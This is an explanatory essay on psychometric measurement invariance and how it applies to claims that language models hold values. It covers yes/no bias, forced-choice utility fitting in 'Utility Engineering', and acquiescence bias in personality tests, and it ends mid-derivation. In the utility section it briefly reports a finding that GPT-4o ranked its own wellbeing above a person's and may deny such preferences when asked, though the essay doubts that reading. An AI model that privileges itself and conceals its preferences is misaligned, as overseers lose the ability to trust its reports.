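# Measurement invariance as a test for attributing values to language models

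## What it means to measure a value, and what has to stay the same

A psychological test has measurement invariance when people with the same level of an attribute get the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to. Without it, a gap between two countries' average scores could come from a difference in the attribute or in how people use the answer scale. Researchers now apply the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They want to know when a model's answers are grounds for saying that it values, for example, honesty over politeness.

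A model's answers depend a good deal on how someone asks the question. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families whether they approved of a course of action and, in a separate conversation, whether they opposed it. A respondent with a settled judgment who answers yes to the first question should answer no to the second, but the models often gave the same answer to both. The most extreme case was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, which had a bias towards "no" of 0.91 on a scale where 1 would mean that it answered no to everything. An auditor who asked only about approval would conclude that this model disapproves of nearly every proposal, while one who asked only about opposition would conclude that it approves of them. At least one auditor would be wrong, and the two answers alone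 are not enough to tell which.

A model is sometimes right to change its answer, though. If a dilemma about assisted dying gains a sentence saying that the patient has repeatedly asked to die, the model may have good reason to answer differently. A meaning-preserving change gives no new reason to answer differently, while a reason-changing change adds, removes or strengthens a relevant consideration. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two and what to conclude when a model's answers don't respect it. Some take a coherent ranking of outcomes as sufficient evidence of values. Others regard apparent values as products of the measuring instrument, attribute values only to a model in a particular context, or hold that values should change only in response to reasons. All of them rely, sometimes implicitly, on ideas about measurement that psychologists developed for people.

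### How researchers get a model to express a value

Elicitation is any procedure that gets a model to express a value. The easiest is to give the model a questionnaire written for people. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 small language models the Big Five Inventory, a standard 44-item personality questionnaire, and the Short Dark Triad, which covers traits such as narcissism. The models answered on a five-point scale. Both questionnaires measure personality, but the same procedure works for values. For example, *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural orientation, uses an index of "emancipative values" from cross-national survey research.

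Dilemmas test a value in a concrete case. Huang's battery contains twenty, on subjects such as sacrificing one person to save others, redistribution and assisted dying. In each, one option is based on weighing costs and benefits and the other on a moral rule. The study also uses forced choice, in which the model must pick one of two options and cannot give a neutral answer. Huang labelled the two verdicts A and B, then swapped the labels and the printed order so that a preference for the letter A or for the first option would not be mistaken for a moral opinion.

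Finally, researchers can look at what a model does. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares the models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour. Huang took an intermediate approach, letting the models state a decision in their own words and having a second model record it as one course of action, the other, or no clear commitment.

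No single procedure for measuring a model's values is obviously the right one. A questionnaire is easy to repeat, but it was tuned on human answers. A forced choice produces a preference even where the model has none. Behaviour has to be scored by a rater, whose own habits can affect the score. Comparing results across procedures therefore matters more than the result of any one of them.

### Constructs and latent variables

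A construct is the attribute that a test is meant to measure, such as how much weight a respondent gives to honesty. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, uses the word for systematic patterns of response and makes no claim about an underlying psychological state. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) takes a similar view, that one can treat a model as a subject of measurement without treating it as a subject of experience. In this usage, "the model values honesty" is a claim about regularities in what the model does, and it can still be false.

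Nobody observes a construct directly. Researchers represent it as a latent variable, a quantity that they infer from several answers. The usual model of how the two connect, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, set out for language models, is a straight line with noise:

score = intercept + loading × latent level + error

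or, for item *i* of a test, Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ. The Greek letter ξ stands for the respondent's level of the construct. The intercept αᵢ is the score to expect from a respondent whose level is zero. The loading λᵢ is the number of points by which the expected score rises when the level rises by one, so an item with a loading near zero carries almost no information about the construct. The error εᵢ covers everything else that moves the answer.

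Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same score. *Relating Measurement Invariance, Cross-Level Invariance, and Multilevel Reliability* (Jak and Jorgensen, 2017) gives the standard definition, which is the variance of the true scores divided by the total variance, where the total is true-score variance plus error variance. If respondents' scores have a variance of 4, and random error accounts for 1 of that, reliability is 3/4.

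Consistent answers are desirable, but they prove little about a model's values. Huang notes that the clash between "approve" and "oppose" is stable over repeated runs, so an auditor who asked the same question a hundred times would get a consistent answer and miss the problem. The auditor would be measuring a response bias, which is a tendency to pick an answer for its position, label or place on the scale, regardless of what the question says.

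Test designers have long used reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates a low level of the construct, to guard against respondents who agree regardless of content. This can backfire. Suppose half the items on a five-point test are reversed and a respondent picks 4 every time. The analyst scores the reversed answers as 2, so the average is 3. As Sühr and colleagues point out, average human scores on a common personality test lie between 2.89 and 3.66, so a respondent who never read the questions can have a typical human average. The analyst can detect the problem only by comparing the two halves. In people, raw scores on the forward and reversed halves correlate negatively, as they should. According to a summary in *GYROval*, Meyer and colleagues found positive correlations in language models.

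### Convergent and discriminant validity

A test can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed the check that most later work builds on. They treat every test as a "trait-method unit", in which part of the score comes from the trait and part from the way of measuring it. To separate the two parts, researchers need to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compare the correlations between the scores.

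Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct. Discriminant validity is low agreement between measures of constructs that should be distinct. The table below shows two traits from a 1934 study of schoolchildren, whose results Campbell and Fiske reprinted as an example. The study measured each trait by two methods, ratings by classmates and a word-association test. The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities.

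| | Courtesy, classmates | Honesty, classmates | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, classmates | (.82) | | | |
| Honesty, classmates | .74 | (.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | .13 | .14 | (.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | .06 | .12 | .27 | (.38) |

The figures for convergent validity are .13 for courtesy and .12 for honesty. Campbell and Fiske wanted such figures to be clearly above zero, which these barely are, and higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. One of those correlations is .14, so the word test for courtesy correlates slightly better with classmates' ratings of honesty than with their ratings of courtesy. Classmates' ratings of the two traits correlate at .74, most likely because the raters had one general impression of each child and reported it twice. (Testing the last condition, that the traits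 should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, requires more than two traits.) A researcher who had only the classmates' ratings would have seen two reliabilities of .80 or better and might well have thought the results good enough to publish.

Using such a table on language models requires several respondents, because a correlation runs across respondents, and methods that really differ. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a matrix in which the methods are asking directly, asking in a paraphrase and asking in another language. Campbell and Fiske describe a continuum from reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, to validity, which is agreement between very different ones. Agreement between paraphrases is close to the reliability end. A model that gives the same answer to ten rewordings of a question has passed a necessary test, but agreement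 between a questionnaire and observed conduct would be much stronger evidence.

Campbell and Fiske note that the distinction between trait and method depends on what the tester wants to measure. For example, a tendency to agree with everything interferes with a measurement of honesty, but it is the trait being studied when the tester is measuring agreeableness towards users. No statistic can therefore determine in advance which changes in a model's answers are noise.

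### Measurement invariance, level by level

Invariance puts the worry about method into a form that a researcher can test. Sühr and colleagues quote the definition that the psychometrician William Meredith gave in 1993. Write F for the distribution of scores X, ξ for the latent level and *g* for a group. The test is invariant with respect to the group if, for every level *y*,

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y).

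Measurement invariance means that once you know a respondent's level on the value being measured, knowing the respondent's group gives you no more information about the score. According to *Correction for measurement error in invariance testing*, all survey research assumes the everyday version of this, that two people with the same opinion will tick the same box.

Invariance requires only that the relation between the level of the construct and the score stay the same. Two groups can score very differently on an invariant test if they differ correspondingly on the construct. It is therefore a mistake to treat any change in the answers as a failure of invariance, as some arguments about language models do, because the level of the construct may have changed too.

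Because the level is latent, researchers cannot directly check whether the definition holds. Instead, they test whether the parameters of the straight-line equation are equal, one type at a time. Each additional type found to be equal allows another kind of comparison.

Configural invariance is the weakest condition. It requires that the same items measure the same construct in every group and that their loadings point in the same direction, though the sizes may differ. Without it, the groups have no common quantity to compare. *Assessing measurement invariance of familism and parental respect across race/ethnicity in adolescents* gives the example of "fussy", which means picky in British English and easily upset in American English, so an item with that word would measure a different construct in each group.

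Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so a one-unit increase in the construct changes the score by the same amount in every group. Fischer and Karl (2019), in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*, explain that a researcher may then compare correlations and profiles across groups, but not levels, because one group's scores may still be higher for reasons unrelated to the construct.

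Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. Any difference between the groups' average scores then reflects a difference in their average levels of the value, since nothing else in the equation for the averages varies with the group. Most claims of the form "this group values honesty more than that one" need scalar invariance.

Strict invariance adds the requirement that error variances be equal. Under scalar invariance, two respondents at the same level have the same expected score, but one group's answers may scatter more widely around it. Meredith's definition concerns the entire distribution of scores, so satisfying it in the straight-line model requires strict invariance.

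In practice a researcher fits a series of statistical models to the answers, forces one more set of parameters to be equal at each step, and watches how much worse the fit becomes. *Psychometric Analysis and Cross‐Cultural Comparisons* did this with Italian and English versions of a sense-of-humour questionnaire. The index of fit, on which 1 is the best possible value, slipped from 0.882 to 0.875 when the loadings had to be equal, and fell to 0.804 when the intercepts had to be equal as well. A common rule of thumb treats a drop of more than 0.01 as a warning. The items seem to track humour about equally well in both languages, then, but the same amount of humour earns different scores. (By the usual standard of 0.95 the fit was poor from the start, so even the first comparison is a little shaky.)

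### Equal values, unequal scores

A case with invented numbers shows what unequal intercepts do. Suppose that a seven-point item measures the weight a model gives to honesty, that the true weight runs from 0 to 10, and that the loading is 0.5 in both English and Japanese. The intercept is 2 in English and 1 in Japanese. Model A has a true weight of 6 and model B a true weight of 8, whatever language they work in. Leaving out the error, these are the scores:

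| | True weight | English score | Japanese score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 | 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 |
| Model B | 8 | 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 | 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 |

Someone who tests model A in both languages will wrongly report that it cares less about honesty in Japanese. Testing A in English and B in Japanese will give both models a score of 5 and hide a real difference. But comparing A with B within either language correctly gives a gap of one point, which is the loading times the true gap of two. If the Japanese loading were 0.25 instead, the gap in Japanese would shrink to half a point, and even the gaps between models could no longer be compared across languages.

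Averaging the two versions does not help much, because the result, 4.5 for model A, depends on which languages the researcher included. Reverse-keyed items can help if the model generally answers one point lower in Japanese. On a reversed item, that lower answer raises the final score by one point, so model A gets 4 on the ordinary item and 6 on the reversed one, and the average of 5 matches the English result. If the cause is a single badly translated item, reverse-keyed items do not help, and the researcher has to find the bad item.

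Languages differ in ways that could shift an intercept. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) gives the example of negative questions. A Japanese speaker who does not agree can answer "Do you not agree?" with *hai*, "yes", confirming the negative, while an English speaker who does not agree may say either "yes" or "no". Models pick up such conventions from their training text, and counting every "yes" as agreement builds the convention into the score.

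### From groups of people to versions of a prompt

Most work on language models uses a new kind of group for *g*. Sometimes the groups are humans and models, and the question is whether a human test transfers to models at all. Sühr and colleagues argue that without invariance, either the test is flawed or the construct works differently in models, if it exists there. Factor analyses of models' questionnaire answers have so far given little evidence that human tests do transfer. But to test whether a value is the model's own, researchers usually compare a single model's answers across several versions of a prompt, and these versions are the groups.

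Psychology offers a precedent in *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015), which extends the definition from groups to occasions of measurement and discusses surveys that reach some people on the web, some by telephone and some face to face. In such surveys, answers may differ between modes because different sorts of people respond to each. This can't explain differences in a language model's answers if the researcher puts every version of the question to the same model. People asked the same question twice may also remember their first answer and try to be consistent, but a researcher can ask a model each version in a fresh conversation, where it has no access to its earlier answers.

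The drawback is that it becomes unclear who the respondent is. It could be the model, meaning a fixed set of trained parameters, or the persona, meaning the character the model presents, whether that is the default assistant or someone described in the prompt. Schwager and colleagues observe that in persona studies the prompt is both the questionnaire and part of the respondent. They combined five personas with five wordings of each of four other parts of the prompt, and counted differences between personas as signal and all other differences as artefact. A researcher studying the default assistant could reasonably sort the same data the other way and treat differences between personas as artefact.

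The respondent could also be a single run, one pass of the model from question to answer. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so a model might pick option A in 70 runs out of 100. If the model is the respondent, it has a moderate leaning toward A, and the variation between runs belongs in the error term. If each run is a respondent, there are 100 respondents, and the variation is disagreement among them.

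The loading in the straight-line equation equals the covariance of score and latent level divided by the variance of the latent level. If one model has one fixed level of honesty, that variance is zero and the loading is undefined, however many times the model is run. To estimate a loading, researchers need respondents whose latent levels differ, so they gather many models or many personas. The estimate then describes how the test works across that collection. Applying it to any one member requires the further assumption that the test works the same way for that member, which is a rather large assumption when the members are personas of a single model.

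The worked example gave the true weights, but a researcher with one model and two prompts has only the two scores, 5 and 4. Those scores fit two explanations equally well: the latent value stayed constant and the intercept shifted, or the intercept stayed constant and the latent value was lower under the second prompt. More items and methods narrow the possibilities, but the researcher still has to judge, on other grounds, whether the second prompt gave the model a reason to weigh honesty differently.

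It is also not obvious how strict the standard should be. Van De Schoot and colleagues report that the strict forms of invariance rarely hold in human surveys, and they describe approximate versions that tolerate small differences between parameters. For example, *GYROval* reports that another researcher's analysis found the index it is based on is not invariant across countries, apart from one component. Christian Welzel, the political scientist who created the index, rejects the strict requirement. He and his colleagues argue that the usual tests penalise the constructs on which societies differ most. Their critics reply that the outside evidence Welzel prefers already assumes comparable scores. It would be odd to hold models to a standard that respected human surveys fail. But this dispute is about comparing different populations, so it is less of an excuse for a model that contradicts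 itself when the wording changes from "approve" to "oppose", since both answers come from the same respondent.

Six kinds of change to the conditions under which a model is questioned recur in this research. Any of them can take the place of *g* in Meredith's definition.

- Paraphrase: the question or item in other words, including the switch from "approve" to "oppose" once the analyst has reversed the scoring.
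- Order: which option comes first on the page.
- Format: digits or letters as labels for the options, or a rating scale, a forced choice or a free sentence as the form of the answer.
- Language: the same story and question in, say, English, Korean and German.
- Task: a direct question about a value, or a choice that the model makes inside some larger piece of work, its deployment context, such as writing a news article.
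- Persona: the default assistant, or a character that the prompt assigns.

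## The view that a coherent ranking of outcomes is enough

Economists attribute preferences to people on fairly thin evidence. If a shopper picks tea over coffee, coffee over water and tea over water, an economist will say that the shopper ranks tea first, without asking about the shopper's inner life. Some researchers apply the same standard to language models, holding that a model has values if its choices over a wide range of outcomes fit a single consistent ranking. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, makes the strongest case for this view.

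### From forced choices to a utility function

In decision theory, a coherent ranking is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two outcomes, the respondent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if a respondent who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. When both conditions hold, a utility function U can represent the ranking by giving each outcome a number, so that U(x) is greater than U(y) exactly when the respondent prefers x to y.

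Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some are personal, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and others are public, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid strike. They showed pairs of outcomes to 23 models, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and told the models to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each model about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. They tested only 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, concentrating on pairs where the preference looked close and on outcomes they had rarely tested.

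A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same pair. To allow for this, the researchers used a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a variance σ². It is as if the respondent drew a fresh value for each of the two outcomes every time and picked the higher one. The probability of preferring x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

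where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose that the fall in poverty has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.36, while the kayak has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.64. The means differ by 1, and the square root of the summed variances is also 1. Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should pick the fall in poverty in about 17 of 20 trials. If both variances were four times as large, the probability would be Φ(0.5), or about 0.69, and the same difference in means would produce only 14 such choices.

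Only the difference between the two means enters the formula, which gives forced choice an advantage over rating scales. Anything that lowers the appeal of both options equally, such as a tendency to score everything lower in Japanese, cancels out. (A bad translation of one outcome does not cancel.)

A computer then adjusts 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome, until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones. The researchers test the ranking by using it to predict the model's choices on pairs left out of the fitting.

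### How coherent the answers are

In a later version of the paper, for the NeurIPS conference, Mazeika and colleagues compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with a simulated respondent that answers at random:

| | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Held-out choices predicted correctly | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Chance that three outcomes form a cycle | about 33% | about 2.5% |

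Confidence measures decisiveness as the share of the 20 answers that went to the more popular option. It usually exceeds 50% even for random answers, because they seldom split exactly 10 to 10. A cycle is a violation of transitivity in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, cycles occurred in under 1% of the sampled triples.

All three measures improve with scale, and the smallest models have barely any ranking of outcomes. The researchers use a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as a proxy for scale. Across models, this score correlates at 0.76 with the accuracy of the predictions and at 0.87 with confidence.

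The result has held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven of them on four narrower sets of outcomes, concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. All 28 fitted rankings predicted at least 88.9% of held-out choices, with a mean of 94.4%. However, the paper also questions whether such rankings motivate anything. Model size seems to matter less than it did. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 93.6%, while DeepSeek-V3.2, which is many times larger, averaged 93.4%.

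### Exchange rates between outcomes

A utility function also makes it possible to calculate how much of one good a model would give up for another. For each good X, such as lives saved in a particular country, Mazeika and colleagues measured the utility of several quantities N and fitted a curve:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X.

Two quantities have the same value when their curves give the same utility. If the curves for American and Japanese lives both have a slope of 0.5 and the Japanese curve is higher by 1.15, one Japanese life has the same utility as exp(1.15 / 0.5), or about ten, American lives.

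Mazeika and colleagues report a rate of roughly ten to one for GPT-4o. They also found that it would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly, which they take as a reason to infer values from many choices instead. *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, a blog post by the pseudonymous Arctotherium, extended the exercise with much the same method.

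These are the paper's most quoted results, but I wouldn't trust the exact ratios very far.

The exchange rate grows exponentially with the gap between the curves. In the example, halving the gap from 1.15 to 0.575 cuts the rate from ten to about three. Small errors in the utilities therefore become large errors in the exchange rate.

It is also unclear how the models interpreted the questions. The prompt describes each outcome as an observation about the world, and Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that each model may assume a different starting point. For example, a model that believes cancer has already been cured may see little value in observing that. The finding about GPT-4o's own wellbeing is also hard to interpret, because the option that the researchers label as the model's self-valuation appears in their data as "You". If GPT-4o answered as a typical human respondent would, "you"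 referred to a person, and the result is little evidence of how it values itself as an AI.

### Why coherence might show more than parroting

Mazeika and colleagues argue against the sceptics' view that a model merely repeats opinions from its training text. Unconnected opinions, they say, would not form a ranking. The model answers each question with no record of its earlier answers, so it can't consult them to stay consistent. Yet thousands of its answers fit on one scale, far better than random answers do.

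The researchers also offer evidence beyond the ranking itself, and the best of it concerns lotteries. A respondent who maximises expected utility should value a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing at the average of the utilities of those two outcomes. The fitting procedure doesn't force this result, because the researchers estimate the lottery's utility from separate choices. Yet the gap between that estimate and the average shrinks as models become more capable, even when the question states no probabilities and the model has to judge how likely each outcome is, such as each result of an election.

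Two other findings support the same view. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers also trained linear probes, simple statistical models that take a network's internal activity as input, to predict the utility of an outcome. The probes did little better than chance on a small model but came close to the accuracy of the fitted utilities on larger ones. AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, the Center's own summary, concludes that model outputs do not merely reflect biases in the training data.

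This argument works against random parroting, but a model could also parrot a coherent source. In most human writing, a fall in poverty is better than a new kayak, and a new kayak is better than an asteroid strike. A model that reproduced the typical judgment in its training text would therefore have transitive preferences too. Different models' preferences would also become more alike as the models got better at reproducing that judgment, which is what Mazeika and colleagues found. They suggest shared training data as the cause, though they argue that utilities have far more structure than a simple bias. Settled preferences about kayaks are also a little odd in a language model, unless it is answering as a person would.

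A defender of the view can reply that the origin of a ranking doesn't matter. People get many of their values from the people around them, and we still count those values as their own. On this account, a model's values are whatever ranking it consistently applies. The disagreement is then about whether having a value requires more than a stable pattern of choice.

The conference version is more careful on this point. It attributes meaningful values to models "in a decision-theoretic sense" and no longer calls the internal utilities "genuine", which the original conclusion did. Mazeika and colleagues also concede that utilities alone do not give a complete account of value. For instance, a utility function can represent an absolute rule against lying only if some outcomes have infinite value.

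### Averaging over both orders

Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. The researchers deal with this by pooling the answers from the two orders, which has the following effect on four imaginary respondents:

| Respondent | Picks x when x is first | Picks x when y is first | Pooled preference for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |
| Flips a coin | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
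| Leans towards x and towards the first option | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 70% |
| Firmly prefers x | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

Pooling answers across both orders makes the respondent that always picks the first option indistinguishable from the one that flips a coin. The Thurstonian model gives x and y equal means in both cases, so it treats both respondents as indifferent. Pooling cannot create a strong preference out of position bias, so it does not explain GPT-4o's 92%. But it does turn an apparent failure of invariance, an answer that changes with the printed order, into evidence of indifference.

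Mazeika and colleagues defend pooling answers from both orders in an appendix. They argue that a model expresses indifference by always picking "A" when the question has no option for indifference. For example, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. The position of the options mattered only when their values were close. They also report that pooling makes the fitted utilities predict held-out choices much better across a wide range of models.

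The car example is good evidence that GPT-4o has a real preference at the extremes, but weaker evidence that it is indifferent in the middle. Suppose GPT-4o also picked "A" in both orders at $2,000 and at $8,000. If that meant indifference, the car would be worth exactly $2,000 and exactly $8,000 to GPT-4o, so it would have to be indifferent between the two sums. A more natural reading would be that it had no settled preference over that range, which would make its ranking incomplete. Testing more sums between $1,000 and $10,000 would help distinguish the two readings, as would adding a neutral option.

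Pooling would also improve prediction if position bias were simply a distortion, so the improvement is not decisive either. Suppose a model prefers x by 0.5 on a scale where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and coming first adds 1.5 to an option's appeal. The model picks x with probability Φ(2.0), or 98%, when x is first and Φ(−1.0), or 16%, when x is second. Pooling the two orders gives 57%, but without the bias the probability would be Φ(0.5), or 69%. Pooling therefore gets the direction of the preference right but understates its strength. It also shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones, which is another reason for caution about exchange rates. Researchers could instead estimate the advantage of coming first as a separate term, as sports ratings do for home advantage.

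### What a good fit leaves unexplained

The held-out test uses new pairs, but the researchers have already placed the outcomes in those pairs on the scale. The fitted model gives each outcome its own mean and variance, and does not include any reason why a kayak ranks where it does. It makes no prediction about a 501st outcome until the language model has been asked to compare that outcome with others. The fitted utilities therefore summarize the choices well but do not explain them.

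A good fit also doesn't show that the scale measures value. Suppose a researcher asked a language model which of two cities was larger. A competent model would give mostly transitive answers, a Thurstonian model would fit them well, and probes might well find population somewhere in the network. The resulting scale would estimate the language model's beliefs about population. *Utility Engineering* calls its scale "utility" because the question is about what the model would prefer. But a model that answered by estimating what most people would prefer could produce the same data.

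The lottery results are a partial answer, since they show that utilities estimated from some choices predict choices of a different kind. The probes may be another, because a probe of the model's internal activity can in principle be applied to a new outcome. Both make it less likely that the ranking is merely a convenient description. However, a model that had learned how a sensible person ranks outcomes could probably also rank gambles on them as that person would.

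### Which changes a value has to survive

Transitivity is itself a kind of invariance. In the Thurstonian formula, the mean for the kayak is the same whether the alternative is a horse or a fall in poverty, so the alternative takes the place of the group in Meredith's definition. This is the only change under which the view inherently requires a value to stay the same, and the large models do well on it.

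Mazeika and colleagues also tested changes in presentation, though only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions and outcomes into six other languages, including Arabic, Korean and Russian. They changed capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typos. They asked which option the model would "select" instead of which it preferred, and replaced the labels A and B with others such as 1 and 2 or Red and Blue. They also put the question after a long, unrelated software-repair task. In every case, the recomputed utilities correlated strongly with the originals.

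These checks cover most of the meaning-preserving changes that people worry about, and the results suggest that the broad ranking is stable. But a correlation over a varied list depends heavily on the extremes. If a model always puts asteroid strikes near the bottom and cures for diseases near the top, the correlation can stay high while outcomes in the middle change places. The correlation also stays the same if every utility shrinks by half, even though the model would then be much less decisive. So strong correlations don't show that a particular exchange rate would stay the same after translation.

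The checks keep the form of the question fixed. The model always makes a forced choice with a one-letter answer, and both of the rewordings the researchers quote ask for the better option. Asking which outcome is worse would be equivalent to Huang's switch from "approve" to "oppose". The software task precedes the question but is unrelated to it, so the check cannot show whether the same ranking would guide a choice that arose within the task.

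Changing the persona alters the utilities. When the researchers told a model to answer as particular politicians, the rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The researchers treat these rankings as simulations of other people, but attribute the default assistant's ranking to the model. Coherence alone can't justify that distinction if the simulated politicians' rankings are coherent too.

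The view also barely addresses how a value should respond to reasons. Its tests check whether choices among a fixed list of outcomes are consistent with each other. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) objects that the true test is whether preferences generalise to new cases, and checks this by varying the outcomes step by step. A model could pass every test in *Utility Engineering* and still have a weaker preference for an outcome after it was made slightly better.

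## The view that apparent values are products of the instrument

Suppose a ten-item honesty questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items and a model answers "agree" to all ten. The answers are consistent and the score is high, but a respondent who agreed with everything would get the same result without caring about honesty. Some psychologists think most published personality profiles of language models arose in roughly this way. In their view, the scores reflect how a model fills in questionnaires, and a different test of the same trait could have produced a different profile.

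### What factor analysis found

Most of the evidence comes from personality tests, because psychologists know how people answer them. In large human samples, the answers tend to fall into five groups, known as the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers find these groups with factor analysis, which identifies items whose scores rise and fall together. For example, people who enjoy parties also tend to start conversations, so items about parties and items about starting conversations load on a single factor, extraversion.

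Early evidence for this view was that models agreed with opposite statements. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave a 50-item test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They calculated each model's "agree bias" by reversing the scores on reverse-keyed items, then subtracting the average for those items from the average for ordinary items. On a five-point scale, a respondent who strongly agrees with everything has an agree bias of 4, and the average in people is close to zero. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models. GPT-4's figure was high but not extreme, since about one person in nine scores higher.

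The same researchers then had each model answer a 60-item test as 100 different personas. None of the models reproduced the five human factors. Yet Cronbach's α, a common index of reliability that rises with the average correlation between items, reached 0.94 for Llama 2, compared with 0.87 for people. An analyst who looked only at α would have concluded that the test worked better on Llama 2 than on humans. (GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern. With one factor per trait, its answers fitted about as well as people's, at 0.78 against 0.79 on an index where 0.95 is the usual standard. But splitting each trait into three sub-traits raised the human figure to 0.90 and lowered GPT-4's to 0.55.)

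Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, treated each of three GPT models as a population and compared about 400 sets of answers from each with those of 365 people. On one questionnaire, which covers "dark" traits with items such as "I enjoy seeing people hurt", the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were too weakly correlated to suggest any common factor. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer every time to some items, which made factor analysis impossible.

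*Personality Without Persons* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, tested 244 models from 49 families. It found the original human items unsuitable for language models and used adapted items instead. Even with the adapted items, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits collapsed into one, with correlations of at least 0.92.

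*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) reached a less negative conclusion, reporting reliable and valid measurements for some models under particular prompts. Signs of the expected structure were stronger in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. But the paper did not check validity with conventional factor analysis, on the grounds that its prompts produced too little random variation between respondents. The results for Llama 2 show why high reliability can't replace that check.

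### Separating the trait from the bias

A failed factor analysis shows that the answers lack the human structure, but it doesn't show what is driving them instead. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, propose that the main cause is a response bias, and they have a way of measuring it. They assume that each answer follows the equation

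xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ.

Here xᵢⱼ is the answer of respondent *i* to item *j*, and m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a five-point scale. The respondent's level of the trait is θᵢ. The keying kⱼ is +1 for an ordinary, or forward-keyed, item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias bᵢ shifts all of a respondent's answers towards the high end of the scale if positive and the low end if negative. The last term is noise.

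This is a version of the straight-line equation used to define measurement invariance, with the loading fixed at +1 or −1 and an intercept that varies between respondents. If biases differ, scalar invariance fails between individual respondents, and two of them with the same trait level can get different scores.

Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. A respondent's average answer is then F = θ + b on forward-keyed items and, before any rescoring, R = 2m − θ + b on reverse-keyed items. The trait θ has opposite signs in the two averages, while the bias b has the same sign in both.

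A test of neuroticism with only two items is enough to show the effect. "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Four invented respondents answer without noise:

| Respondent | Trait θ | Bias b | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Calm person | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model that leans high | 3 | +1 | 4 | 4 |
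| Model that leans low | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The two people differ only in the trait, so the one who gives the higher answer to the first item gives the lower answer to the second, and the correlation between the items is negative. The two models differ only in bias, so the same model gives the higher answer to both items, and the correlation is positive. A researcher who used only the first item would give the anxious person and the first model the same score of 4.

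In general, the covariance of the two averages across respondents is

Cov(F, R) = Cov(θ + b, −θ + b) = Var(b) − Var(θ).

The constant 2m drops out because it is the same for everyone. The result is negative when respondents differ more in the trait than in the bias, and positive when they differ more in the bias. If trait and bias are independent, F and R both have the variance Var(θ) + Var(b). Dividing the covariance by this gives the correlation ρ, and a little rearranging gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

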